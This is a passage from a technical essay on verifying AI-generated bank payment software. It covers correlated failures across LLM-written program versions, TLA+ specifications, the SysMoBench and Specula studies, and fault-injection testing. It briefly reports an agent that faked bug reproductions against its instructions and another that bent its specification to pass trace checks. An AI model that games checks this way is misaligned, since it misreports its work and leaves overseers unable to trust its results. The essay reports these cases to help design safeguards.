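To measure whether two programs fail together, Nogueira and colleagues compare the number of tests that both fail, *O*, with the number expected by chance. If the programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests,

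*E* = *F*₁*F*₂ / *T*

*Z* = (*O* − *E*) / √( *F*₁*F*₂(*T* − *F*₁)(*T* − *F*₂) / (*T*²(*T* − 1)) )

Suppose two versions each fail 10 of 100 tests. If their failures were independent, they would share 10 × 10 / 100 = 1 failure on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.90. If they share six, *Z* = (6 − 1) / 0.90, or about 5.5. A *Z* near zero is consistent with independence, but 5.5 would almost never occur by chance.

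On ordinary tests, the average *Z* was 2.04, and on average 66% of each problem's pairs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts. An average of 2.04 is higher than it looks because two programs that fail exactly the same tests score only √(*T* − 1), so no pair can score above 3 with ten tests. On edge cases, the average rose to 3.39. Nogueira and colleagues interpret this as stronger correlation, but part of the rise comes from the larger number of tests, which raises the maximum to about 4.4.

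They then simulated voting and compared the gain in reliability with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. A program or group counted as reliable on a problem if it passed every test.

| Group | Share of the possible gain, three versions | Share of the possible gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| One model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
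| One programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. If the versions had failed independently, five would have reached about 0.95. Asking the same model again is the easiest way to get more versions, but it improves reliability the least. Asking it for an unconventional solution hardly helps.

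Mixing models helps more, but the benefit depends on which models are mixed. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.69 of the possible gain with five versions, while one pair of weak models did worse with voting than without. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone. A bank with one good model and several mediocre ones would do better using only the good one.

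Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed contained the same mistake, although their 16 different failure patterns made them look diverse. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, without accounting for how the values were arranged in it. Elsewhere, 254 programs timed out because they used a slow method, and 209 of those came from four models.

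### How far contest problems stand for a payments service

Nogueira and colleagues regard contest problems as a best case for independence, because each one is small and clearly specified and has a single right answer. Real specifications are ambiguous, and several models may resolve an ambiguity in the same wrong way. This argument is persuasive for translated programs, because every version starts from the same COBOL source. If that source relied on CICS to undo half-finished transfers but does not mention it, all the versions can lack the rollback, and using different models does little to prevent this.

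In other respects, the contest results may overstate how often voting would fail in a real service. The team chose medium-difficulty problems, which models often fail, whereas much of a payments program is routine. It also counted a vote as failed whenever most versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed and a bank could have detected the disagreement.

The study did not include the largest models. Its stronger models had less correlated failures than its weaker ones, so the failures of today's best models might be less correlated still. However, samples from the same strong model still failed together, especially on edge cases. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may well be on inputs that are hard for all of them. Checking whether failures are independent gets harder as programs improve, because joint failures become too rare to count. Butler and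 Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need.

Voting is harder to operate for a payments service, which keeps balances, than for a contest program that reads its input, prints an answer and stops. If one version miscalculates a balance, its results for that account will probably differ from the others' until somebody repairs its data. The UCLA team made such repairs by copying data from the versions in the majority, which required all the versions to store the same variables. Knight and Leveson objected that such rules remove much of the diversity. The voter also needs to recognise when answers differ only in harmless ways, and the versions, like identical replicas, must all process payments in one agreed order.

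### Varying the replication layer

Researchers have also tried to generate diversity in the replication layer itself. Galápagos (2024), an early step, aimed to guard against compiler bugs. It used a model to rewrite individual functions and formal tools to check that each new version was equivalent to the original. It handled only functions that compute a result from their inputs and change nothing else, so it could not handle most of a consensus protocol.

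Vogel, Berger and Kapitza (2026), in *PatchyBFT*, published in September, removed that restriction by replacing formal equivalence with tests. Their system works on existing Rust implementations of three protocols: PBFT, the Byzantine protocol by Castro and Liskov, a newer Byzantine protocol called HotStuff, and Raft. Several models rewrite one function at a time, and each rewrite then has to pass a series of checks:

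1. The code compiles and passes the project's own tests.
2. A clone detector does not find it too similar to the original, and the compiled machine code differs.
3. A replica with the new function works alongside three unmodified ones, including after a leader crash.
4. Four replicas, each with a different mixture of new functions, work together in a simulated network, again with a leader crash.

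For PBFT, 19.4% of the rewrites by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, passed the checks before the final simulation, compared with 6.5% of those by open-weight models. In the best case, rewrites replaced 65% of the original lines. The share was lower for Raft, where no model managed to vary any of the nine functions over 100 lines long. A successful rewrite cost less than ten cents, and the varied version of PBFT ran about as fast as the original.

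The final simulation exposed seven bad rewrites that had passed every earlier check. Three were faulty on their own, and four caused problems only in certain combinations. After the team removed them, all 100 simulated runs succeeded, and a real cluster then processed 3.3 billion requests in 24 hours without a fault. The 24-hour run is better evidence than the 100 simulated runs that the varied replicas work in normal operation, because earlier runs of the same simulation had determined which rewrites to remove.

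Neither result shows that the replicas fail independently. Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that their work "cannot show fault-independence". Their checks show that the code looks different and compiles differently, but the programs in the Nogueira study also looked different and still failed together. In one scenario in their security analysis, a deployment stays safe even if a tenth of the rewritten functions contain new faults, provided that at least 90% of those faults are independent, but they did not measure that percentage.

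In their examples, models removed three known bugs from functions they were rewriting, without any hint that the bugs were there. One of these bugs had let a faulty replica impersonate others. In another case, a model detected that PBFT was using the wrong quorum size but could not correct it. The fix needed an extra input to the function, which the rules forbade, so every variant would have kept the bug.

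This kind of variation would be of limited use to the bank. The bank would give up the main advantage of an established replication layer, which is that it has long been used elsewhere. Variation also would not correct the wrong fee, because every replica would still run the same payments program on top of the replication layer. It makes more sense in systems such as those that manage digital currencies, where attackers look for a single bug that would let them take over every replica.

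### Checking the answer instead of outvoting it

Comparing two versions can protect against wrong payments even if the system can't tell which version is right. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they disagreed for too long. Swedish railways turned the signals red when their programs disagreed. The bank could have two different models translate the payments program and hold any payment on which the results differ. Correlated failures reduce the benefit but don't remove it. In the example with awkward dates, a single version pays the wrong amount on 0.3% of payments. With the pair, that falls to at most 0.09%, and staff have to check the 0.42% on which only one version is wrong.

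*Recovery blocks* replace the comparison with an *acceptance test*, a check that a result is reasonable. One version runs at a time, and a second takes over only if the first one's result fails the test:

```
save the balances
for version in [generated program, simpler program]:
    result = version(payment)
    if result passes the acceptance test:
        return result
    restore the balances
refuse the payment and alert an operator
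```

For a transfer, the test might check that the money leaving one account equals the money reaching the other plus the fee, and that no balance falls below its limit. The payment must not leave the bank before the test, because restoring the balances would not bring it back. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment with professional programmers in which a recovery block with two versions masked about 70% of the failures that the first version alone would have had. The second version did not need all the functions of the first, which saved money.

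The weak point of recovery blocks is the acceptance test. It would catch a payment that creates money from nothing, but it would miss a fee of 0.38 that should be 0.37, because both amounts look reasonable. If one model writes both the program and the test, the same misunderstanding may end up in both, so recovery blocks still need some independence between the two. A person who knows the business should write the test, or at least check it closely. This is realistic because the test is much shorter than the program.

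The *Simplex* design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for control systems, relies on a small part of the software for safety. A complex program normally controls the aircraft or machine, while a simple, thoroughly checked program stands by. Before each command takes effect, a monitor calculates whether the simple program could still bring the system back to safety after it. If not, the simple program takes over immediately. As long as the monitor and the simple program are correct and the hardware works, the machine stays within its safe limits whatever faults the complex program contains.

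| Arrangement | What people have to trust | Wrong payments that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions, majority vote | The voter, and that versions rarely share mistakes | Two versions make the same mistake |
| Two versions, hold on disagreement | The comparison, and that versions rarely share mistakes | Both versions make the same mistake |
| Recovery block | The acceptance test | The wrong result looks reasonable |
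| Simplex | The monitor and the simple program | The wrong result is within the safe limits |

Simplex suits aircraft better than banks because engineers can often describe safe flight as a range of speeds and angles, but no such range separates a right fee from a wrong one. A bank can still use Simplex to guard against the worst outcomes by having the monitor enforce a few firm rules, such as never paying the same invoice twice and never letting the day's payments exceed the money available. If an action by the generated program would break a rule, a small program written by people would take over. This backup might accept only plain transfers between accounts, so wages would still arrive, but standing orders and fee changes would wait for a repair.

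## Specification: stating what the generated code must do

An acceptance test or a monitor can enforce only what somebody has specified. But when a bank translates an old program, people use "specification" to mean four different things.

| What "the specification" can mean | Example for the payments program | Where the bank can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The old program's behaviour, bugs included | A fee of 0.375 becomes 0.37 | The COBOL source and its past outputs |
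| The business rules | The price list promises ordinary rounding, so the fee is 0.38 | Contracts, price lists, laws, experienced staff |
| The guarantees under concurrency and failure | Two withdrawals at the same moment can't spend the same money | Often nowhere |
| The service targets | 99.99% availability, an RTO of two minutes, an RPO of zero, 99% of payments answered within half a second | Management and regulators |

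The old behaviour and the business rules can contradict each other. In the rounding example of the previous section, a replica that charged 0.38 was wrong because the COBOL original charged 0.37. But if the bank's price list specifies ordinary rounding, the COBOL has been wrong all along and the translation has fixed it by accident. Tests of functional equivalence can't settle which charge is right, because they use the original as the standard. Someone at the bank has to choose, and the price list isn't necessarily the better guide, since other programs may rely on 0.37 and their totals would stop matching.

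The guarantees under concurrency are harder to recover. The original payments program handled one request at a time on one machine. According to lecture slides from KAUST, a Saudi university, requests on such a machine take effect in a single order without any extra work, so the programmers had no reason to write that guarantee down. If a model translates the program from the source alone, the guarantee can be lost, and a faithful translation running on two servers could pay out 160 from an account holding 100.

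### Linearizability and read-your-writes

In *Consistency Models*, Lloyd and Freedman describe a consistency model as a contract between a distributed system and the applications that run on it. *Linearizability* is one of the strictest models. Informally, it means that the copies behave like one machine, and every operation seems to happen at a single instant between when the customer sends the request and when the answer arrives.

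*Linearizability* (Herlihy and Wing, 1990) defines this precisely using a *history*, a record of when each operation started and finished and what it returned. A history is linearizable if its operations can be arranged in a sequence where a single copy processing them in that order would return the same results, and where any operation that finished before another started comes before it. An unfinished operation may be included or left out.

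In these histories, Ana, Ben and Carla share an account that starts at 100. The numbers in brackets are seconds.

| History | Linearizable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana withdraws 80 (0 to 3). Ben reads 100 (1 to 2). | Yes | The operations overlap, so Ben's can come first |
| Ana withdraws 80 (0 to 3). Ben reads 20 (1 to 2). | Yes | The withdrawal can take effect before Ana gets her confirmation |
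| Ana withdraws 80 (0 to 3). Ben reads 100 (4 to 5). | No | The withdrawal had finished before Ben's read began |
| Ana withdraws 80 (0 to 5). Ben reads 20 (1 to 2). Carla reads 100 (3 to 4). | No | Ben's answer puts the withdrawal before second 2, and Carla's puts it after second 3 |
| Ana withdraws 80 (0 to 3). Ben withdraws 80 (1 to 4). The bank approves both. | No | In either order, the account holds only 20 when the second withdrawal comes |

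*Read-your-writes* is a much weaker guarantee. *Session Guarantees for Weakly Consistent Replicated Data* (Terry, Demers and colleagues, 1994) defines it to mean that reads within a session reflect earlier writes in that session. Ben's outdated answer of 100 in the third history doesn't violate this guarantee, because Ana made the withdrawal. If Ana had read 100 at second 4, that would have violated it. The double withdrawal in the last row also satisfies read-your-writes, since neither customer had written anything before. Read-your-writes may therefore be good enough for showing a balance on a phone, but not for approving a withdrawal.

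Linearizability applies to one object at a time, so it does not cover everything a bank needs. If each account is linearizable but a transfer consists of two separate operations, an auditor who adds up both accounts between the two operations will find money missing. Jepsen, which tests distributed databases, recommends a guarantee called *strict serializability* for operations that span several objects. Consistency in the CAP theorem means linearizability, so a bank that requires it for withdrawals must turn some customers away during a partition. The isolated servers could still show balances, marked with the time of the last update.

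### The double withdrawal in TLA+

TLA+ is a language for describing concurrent systems, designed by Leslie Lamport. A TLA+ specification lists the variables that make up the system's state, the actions that can change them, and the properties that must hold. The specification below describes the faulty design in which the two copies of the program share a store but read the balance and write it back in separate steps. Each request is for 80.

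```
EXTENDS Integers
CONSTANT Requests
VARIABLES balance, paid, seen, step

Init == /\ balance = 100
        /\ paid = 0
        /\ seen = [r \in Requests |-> 0]
        /\ step = [r \in Requests |-> "new"]

Read(r) == /\ step[r] = "new"
           /\ seen' = [seen EXCEPT ![r] = balance]
           /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![r] = "checking"]
           /\ UNCHANGED <<balance, paid>>

Approve(r) == /\ step[r] = "checking"
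              /\ seen[r] >= 80
              /\ balance' = seen[r] - 80
              /\ paid' = paid + 80
              /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![r] = "approved"]
              /\ UNCHANGED seen

Refuse(r) == /\ step[r] = "checking"
             /\ seen[r] < 80
             /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![r] = "refused"]
             /\ UNCHANGED <<balance, paid, seen>>

Next == \E r \in Requests : Read(r) \/ Approve(r) \/ Refuse(r)

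BooksBalance == balance + paid = 100
Answered == \A r \in Requests : <>(step[r] \in {"approved", "refused"})
```

`/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step, as in `balance'`. `BooksBalance` is an *invariant*, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. `Answered` is a liveness property, where `<>` means "eventually".

A *model checker* is a program that works through the reachable states of such a description. TLC, the usual one for TLA+, starts from the initial state, applies every action possible there, checks the invariant in each new state, and repeats this from the new states until it finds no more or reaches a set limit. With two requests there are 13 reachable states. In one, the bank has approved both withdrawals, the balance is 20 and 160 has gone out, for a total of 180. TLC prints the shortest path to that state: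 read, read, approve, approve.

The four steps can happen in six orders, four of which end in that state. Those four are rare on real servers because a copy normally writes the new balance within milliseconds of reading the old one. TLC checks rare orders as thoroughly as common ones, which is its main advantage over ordinary tests. If the designer merges reading and deciding into one action, only five states remain, and the books balance in all of them.

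The seemingly obvious invariant for a bank account, "the balance never falls below zero", does not catch the fault in this design, because the balance ends at 20.

The specification must also state which faults it assumes, and the code above assumes none. For the payments program, a reasonable list would be:

- Any copy of the program may crash at any moment and restart.
- The network may delay, lose or repeat messages.
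- Fewer than half of the database's replicas are down at once.
- No server sends wrong answers on its own account.

The specification models each possible fault as another action. For example, a lost confirmation returns an approved request to "new", because the customer tries again. If the requests were for 40 instead of 80, the program could then pay one of them twice, a state TLC would never reach without the extra action. `BooksBalance` would still hold, since the remaining 20 and the 80 paid out make 100. The specification therefore needs another invariant, that no request is paid more than once, and the program needs the request identifiers described earlier.

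The liveness property also needs assumptions. One is *fairness*, which means that a step that stays possible eventually happens. Without it, TLC will report a run in which both copies do nothing forever. Another is that the network does not lose every confirmation. Since "eventually" sets no deadline, the bank has to measure response times and its other service targets on the running system.

Real systems have far more than 13 states. In one search described below, TLC generated 1.9 billion states, 393 million of them distinct. Markus Kuppe's slides for FM India (2023) describe a bug in Amazon's DynamoDB that TLC found after informal proofs and extensive fault-injection testing had missed it. The shortest path to the bug took 35 steps. When TLC finds no errors, that result covers only the sizes it checked, such as two requests on one account.

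It also covers only the description, not the code. Raft has had a TLA+ specification for years, yet the bugs that Lim reports in Raft libraries violate Raft's central invariant. In *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, Davis calls the task of keeping the specification and the code consistent *conformance checking*. A common method is *trace validation*, in which engineers record the sequence of steps the real program takes and check whether the specification allows it.

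### SysMoBench: describing the code or reciting the textbook

SysMoBench measures how well AI models write TLA+ specifications of existing code. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, chose eleven systems, from a simple lock of about 200 lines to the 5,360 lines with which ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service, elects its leader. Each specification goes through four phases:

1. Syntax: whether it is valid TLA+.
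2. Runtime: whether TLC can run it without errors.
3. Conformance: whether it allows the steps that the real system took in recorded runs.
4. Invariants: whether properties written by experts hold in it.

*Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?*, published in May 2026 by SIGOPS, an association of operating-systems researchers, reports newer results from the same team. Leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. The team had become suspicious when Claude produced a polished specification of etcd's version of Raft that turned out to be the one in the Raft paper's appendix, with hardly anything specific to etcd.

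Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper's leader election misstated how servers store votes. Each ZooKeeper server keeps only the latest vote from each other server. In Sonnet's version, the server adds each new vote to a set and keeps the old ones, a pattern common in textbooks. A server that had voted for B and then for C would count as having voted for both, which can't happen in ZooKeeper.

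The same specification also kept servers from catching up with a new round through a message, which happens in every election. When a ZooKeeper server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it moves to round 2 and then processes the message. Sonnet merged these steps into one condition that accepts only messages from the server's own round or earlier, so in the specification the server ignores the message. An engineer checking this specification would get false alarms about the votes and miss any bug in how servers catch up with a new round. A bank could have the same trouble if a model specified a textbook bank account but left out the bank's own rule about when the daily limit resets.

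The models also had a good deal of help, because people listed which actions to describe and which details to leave out for each system, and wrote the invariants. Murat Demirbas, a distributed-systems researcher, argues in a 2026 review of the benchmark that deciding what to leave out is the hardest skill in TLA+, and that invariants are the hardest part to write. He also worries that the conformance score favours line-by-line copies of the code over good abstractions. His concern is fair, although the benchmark does need some protection against models reproducing textbook specifications. In the 2025 tests, the models' specifications violated 8.3% of the safety properties but 41.9% of the liveness properties, often because fairness assumptions were missing or wrong.

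Scores have since risen. SysMoBench's leaderboard data of 28 April 2026 list Gemini 3.1 Pro at 86.6 overall and Claude Opus 4.7 at 82.8. Specula, an agent that the benchmark's developers built around Opus 4.7, scores 100 on all eleven systems. For the eleven models without an agent, the data imply averages of about 70% for conformance and 62% for invariants. These are well above the averages in the article, which does not explain the difference. A comment in the data file still describes its numbers as placeholders, so they are best treated as a rough ranking. Newer models have also appeared since the data were published.

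### How Specula gets from 81% to 100%

A perfect score on a benchmark by the same team is weak evidence by itself, particularly as Specula checks its own drafts with the methods the benchmark uses. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence from tests on five further systems, including MongoDB, using invariants the team wrote by hand. Specula again scored 100%, while Claude Opus 4.8, the model it ran on, averaged 81% by itself and 82% with the standard TLA+ tools.

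The difference comes from how Specula tests each draft. The agent reads the code, documents and bug reports, then proposes invariants and must cite evidence for each. It describes the system in TLA+, adds logging to the real program and compares the recorded runs with the description. TLC then searches for violations. The agent tries to reproduce each one in the real program, and if it fails, it repairs the description or the invariant.

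On the five systems, Specula found 62 bugs, the plain model found two, and the model with the TLA+ tools found three. Across 48 open-source systems, Specula has found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new. Cheng, Su and colleagues had reported 89 bugs by July, of which the maintainers had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. The median cost per system was $57 and the median time was 3.7 hours, compared with months of work for a human expert.

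One of the bugs, in HashiCorp's Raft library, would matter to a bank that relies on failover. A leader whose disk has stalled can't store new entries but keeps sending heartbeats, so the followers never start an election. As a result, the cluster can't commit anything or replace its leader.

Specula's results still depend on the quality of the underlying model. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula found 10 of the 62 bugs, and in six cases the agent faked a reproduction by putting the program directly into an illegal state, which its instructions forbade. With Haiku 4.5, the smallest model tested, it found none. Specula also checks few liveness properties. They make up less than 1% of its invariants, though TLC also searches for deadlocks.

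### When one model writes both the code and the specification

Suppose the bank uses one model to write both the payments program and its specification, and both treat a retried request as a new request. The program pays twice after a lost confirmation, but TLC finds no violation because the specification allows it. The check shows only that the program and the specification share an assumption. The correlated failures described in the previous section make this quite likely, and a specification written by a second model may contain the same assumption.

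An agent may also bend the specification to get a clean result. In one Specula run on the Raft code of the Kudu database, the agent made its specification match the recorded executions by having a follower always delete the rest of its log when new entries arrive. In that version, a delayed message could erase a committed entry. TLC exposed the mistake because the specification violated *state machine safety*, the rule that two servers never commit different entries at the same position. That rule comes from the Raft paper, so it was independent of the agent.

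Supporters of AI-written specifications can point out that a specification doesn't need an independent author to be useful. Writing one makes vague assumptions explicit, and the model checker tests combinations the author never considered. This was true before AI. In *Learn about TLA+ and the formal verification of Apache BookKeeper*, Vanlightly (2021) wrote a TLA+ description of a storage system from its code, mainly to learn how the system worked, and found one bug in the protocol and another in the code.

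AI-written specifications have had similar successes. In *Verifying Consensus Protocols from LLM-assisted TLA+*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built TLAssist, a partly automated tool for protocols that broadcast a message reliably even if some servers send false information. They applied it to five protocols, and it exposed a flaw in one from a paper that had won an award at a leading security conference in 2025. The flaw broke the protocol's *totality*, the guarantee that if one honest server accepts a message, all honest servers eventually do.

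Baris Erdem's *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) describes a case in which nobody gave the tool any properties to check. A program that holds a lease from etcd receives confirmations that etcd has renewed it. If the program gives up the lease before reading a confirmation, it can still read that the renewal succeeded and might go on acting as the primary. Erdem's tool used the source code and four recorded runs to write an invariant that forbids this, and TLC found a six-step violation at a cost of about 30 cents. The violation matched an open bug report that postdates the AI model's training data. Erdem cautions that this is one case, and that a careful person would have noticed the problem in the recorded runs.

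These results disprove the strongest version of the objection, that an AI-written specification can only repeat what the code does. But they don't test the bank's situation, because no experiment here had a model specify code that it had written itself. Specula's successes came mostly from established projects that people wrote, and TLAssist's from published protocols.

Another reason to expect weaker results on newly generated code is that it has no development history. Of the invariants that Specula proposed, 74% relied partly on bug reports and developer discussions, and 43% on earlier fixes and tests. The bank can supply the history of the COBOL original, but that seldom mentions leases or replicas. A model would therefore have little evidence besides the generated code for the guarantees under concurrency and failure, so the circularity is worst for those guarantees.

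### What people still have to decide

About half of the violations that Specula tried to reproduce came from mistakes in its own descriptions or invariants, and most of the rest were real bugs. An established system's behaviour and documents usually show whether a violation is a real bug. With a new payments program, the agent could change a sound invariant because the program breaks it. People at the bank should therefore approve the invariants before the model writes the code, and the agent should not be able to change them without their consent.

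Some requirements cannot be inferred from the code. MongoDB can be set to confirm an entry as soon as a majority of servers hold it in memory, before any has written it to disk. This makes writes faster, but confirmed data can be lost if a power cut hits several servers. Specula concluded from the project's history that MongoDB's developers intended this, and replaced the textbook invariant with a weaker one. The weaker invariant described MongoDB correctly, but no one can determine from MongoDB's source or history whether a bank may lose a confirmed payment in a power cut.

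The same goes for whether the fee is 0.37 or 0.38, how many machines may fail at once, whether an isolated server should refuse withdrawals, and how long an outage customers can tolerate. A model can list these questions and draft answers in TLA+, including most of the actions, which are the longest part. People have to check a much shorter part, which in the withdrawal example is three rules (the books balance, no request is paid twice, every request gets an answer) and the four assumptions about faults. Staff who have never seen TLA+ can judge all seven in plain English if someone who knows the language confirms that the formal version means the same thing.

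## Testing with injected faults

A clean TLC run covers only the bank's description of the payments program. Ordinary tests run the real code, but only while everything around it works, so they miss errors that appear when something breaks, such as a missing rollback or a repeated payment.

*Differential testing* runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and treats every difference as a possible bug. *Fault injection* crashes machines and drops, delays or repeats messages while the program runs. *Deterministic simulation* runs a whole cluster under one controlled clock and one random seed, so that engineers can replay any failure exactly. Each method can miss faults that another would find.

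| Fault | Differential testing | Fault injection on real machines | Deterministic simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The translation turns a fee of 0.375 into 0.38 | Finds it | Misses it, unless someone wrote a check for fees | The same |
| A crash between two steps loses £100 | Misses it | Finds it if a crash falls in the gap | Finds it and can replay it |
| Two messages in a rare order corrupt a balance | Misses it | Probably misses it | Probably finds it, given enough runs |
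| A disk reports data as stored too early | Misses it | Finds it if the test cuts the power | Misses it, unless the simulated disk does the same |
| The old program has always charged the wrong fee | Misses it | Misses it, unless someone wrote a check for fees | The same |

### Running both programs on the same payments

The bank can start with recorded inputs and then run both programs on live traffic, with a proxy copying each request to both. Customers receive only the old program's answers. The new program works on its own copy of the data and sends its payments to a dummy clearing house.

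The more often customers trigger a fault, the sooner it appears. Suppose the fee is 0.5% of the amount. The COBOL code drops the extra digits and the translation rounds, so the fees differ on about half of all payments. At 50 payments a second, the first difference appears almost immediately.

A date fault can stay hidden much longer. Suppose the COBOL program stores years as two digits and reads 00 to 59 as 2000 to 2059. The Java translation uses SimpleDateFormat, an older but still common date class that places a two-digit year between 80 years before today and 20 years after it. Both programs read an end date of "41" as 2041. But a standing order for a new 25-year mortgage ends in "51", which the COBOL program reads as 2051 and the translation as 1951. The translation therefore treats the order as expired and doesn't pay it. If these orders fall due on the first of the month, a parallel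 run from the 5th to the 25th won't reveal the fault. Replaying older inputs with the date set to match would help, which is easy if the program already takes the date from each command, as replication requires.

Many differences are harmless. If Ana and Ben each try to withdraw 80 from an account holding 100, the old program may approve Ana's withdrawal and the new one Ben's, and both results are correct. Reference numbers and timestamps differ every time. With 4.3 million payments a day, a false alarm on one in a thousand gives the staff 4,300 cases to examine daily, so they will write rules for ignoring differences. These rules need as much care as the tests, because a rule that ignores differences of up to one cent would remove many false alarms but also hide the rounding fault completely.

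One real difference also causes later ones, because an account charged the wrong fee has a different balance from then on. To stop these from accumulating, the bank can replace the new program's data with a copy of the old program's every night.

Even a perfect parallel run covers only what happened while it lasted, and the dummy clearing house always answers.

### Breaking the service on purpose

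*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between AI agents, gives the usual reason for injecting faults: many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Standard tools can produce them on demand. NetEm, for example, drops, delays, duplicates and corrupts real network traffic.

The testers should choose which faults to inject from the assumptions in the bank's specification. They should crash each copy of the program, interfere with its messages, and stop up to two of the database's five replicas. To test for the missing rollback, they would repeatedly kill a server during transfers and check after each restart that the accounts still add up. To test for the repeated payment, they would let a payment go through, drop the confirmation, and check that the retry doesn't move the money a second time.

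Combinations of faults are harder to test than single faults because there are so many of them. In a test run that sends 200 messages, there are 200 ways to drop one message, 19,900 ways to drop two and about 1.3 million ways to drop three. *Lineage-driven fault injection* reduces the number of combinations to test by targeting what a successful result depended on. If a payment survived because two replicas had stored it, the tool removes those two and not a third that played no part.

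An injected fault also has to take effect. A test that drops a message the servers never send will pass without showing whether the system can tolerate a lost message. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares two ways of planting bugs in the code of OpenStack, a system for running clouds, to see how the rest of the system responds. AI models can write bugs that suit the surrounding code, whereas the traditional method needs a prepared rule for each pattern. According to the study, realistic injection still requires a check that the planted bug was activated, as well as a representative workload and a way to recognise system-level failures.

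Error-handling code deserves the most attention. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used distributed systems, including Cassandra and Redis. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users had an outage or lost data. In 92% of the 48, the system had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Some of the handlers were empty, and others contained only a note to finish them later. One handler containing only such a note brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines, according to a letter in ACM Queue.

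In the payments program, the same mistake could look like this:

```
try:
    store(payment)
except ConnectionLost:
    pass    # TODO: decide whether to retry
confirm(payment)
```

If the connection to the database breaks, the program shows the customer a payment confirmation, although the payment may never have been stored. Every test with a working database passes, so these tests don't reveal the error.

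People wrote the systems in that study, so the percentages may not carry over to generated code. But a translation is particularly weak here, because the COBOL relied on CICS to undo half-finished transfers and contains no handler for the model to translate. The model has to invent one.

Yuan and colleagues wrote a simple checker that looks for these mistakes by reading the source code and flagging suspicious handlers. It found 143 bugs and bad practices in nine systems, and they estimate that it could have prevented over 30% of the catastrophic failures. Three machines or fewer were enough to reproduce almost all of the 198 failures, though the order of events often mattered. A bank therefore doesn't need a copy of its whole data centre to find most faults of this kind.

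### Judging a run by what the clients saw

A test that injects hundreds of crashes and lost messages also needs a way to judge whether the service behaved correctly. Jepsen, the best-known tool for this, treats the system as a black box. *Correctness in distributed systems* (Bolina, 2024) describes how Red Hat engineers used it to test their own Raft library, jgroups-raft. Jepsen installs the system on several machines, sends it operations from a separate control machine, and injects faults. It records when each operation started and finished and what it returned. After the run, a checker searches this history for violations.

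To check linearizability, the checker looks for an order of the operations that would explain every answer. In the history below, Ana and Ben share an account with a daily limit of 500, and both change the limit. Ana's app gets no reply at first, so it retries.

| Operation | Start (seconds) | End (seconds) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana sets the limit to 100 | 0 | 9 | Confirmed, on the second attempt |
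| Ben reads the limit | 2 | 3 | 100 |
| Ben sets the limit to 200 | 4 | 5 | Confirmed |
| Ben reads the limit | 10 | 11 | 100 |

Ben's first answer is possible only if Ana's change took effect before second 3. Ben's own change came later, so the last read should return 200. Placing Ana's change after Ben's would explain the last answer but not the first. No order explains both answers, so the checker reports a violation.

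The servers carry out Ana's change twice because the retry has a new identifier. Burgelin and colleagues report this bug in the published code of Bodega, a recent consensus protocol, although their agent found it while writing proofs, not by testing. The replicas agree with one another throughout, so a test that only compares them would miss the bug. Detecting it requires a record of what the clients saw.

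The search can be slow because ten operations that all overlap have 3.6 million possible orders. An operation that never gets an answer enlarges the search further, because it may take effect at any later moment or not at all. Testers therefore keep histories short or check each account separately, and add faster checks, such as whether the balances still add up to the same total.

In jgroups-raft, Jepsen revealed two problems that the library's own tests had missed. One kind of read used the local server's data, which could be out of date. The library also updated the leader and the term separately, so a client could see a new leader paired with an old term. *Modeling the Raft Distributed Consensus Protocol in LNT* (2020) reports that Jepsen had been used on more than twenty systems by 2020 and had found problems in almost all of them. But Jepsen only finds bugs that occur during the run,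 and Bolina mentions a concurrency bug that jgroups-raft's own tests caught by setting up one specific scenario.

### One clock and one seed

On real machines, a test that fails on Monday may pass on Tuesday, because the messages arrive in a slightly different order. Deterministic simulation removes this uncertainty by making every choice itself:

```
random = generator(seed)
until the test is over:
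    pick one event at random:
        deliver, drop or repeat a waiting message
        crash or restart a server
        move the clock forward to the next timeout
    carry out the event
    check the invariants
```

The simulator always produces the same run from the same seed. If a payment is lost in run 48,213, an engineer can repeat the run with extra logging to see how it happens. The simulator also skips waiting periods, so a ten-second timeout doesn't delay the test.

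Testing speed matters because some bugs appear only when messages arrive in a rare order. If a bug appears in one run out of 10,000, then 10,000 random runs have about a 37% chance of missing it, and 50,000 runs have a 0.7% chance. Some tools choose the orders instead of relying on chance alone. ModelFuzz, described in *Model-guided Fuzzing of Distributed Systems* (2024), intercepts the messages between servers and controls the order in which they arrive, using a TLA+ model of the system to guide its choices. A bank that has already written a TLA+ specification could reuse it this way, though its engineers would have to map the program's events onto the steps in the model.

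The drawback is that the simulator must control everything in the program. A single thread that reads the real clock can make two runs with the same seed differ. Engineers can design the program for simulation from the start, or run the complete system inside an environment that controls everything beneath it, such as the one Antithesis sells.

### The heartbeat that changed the term

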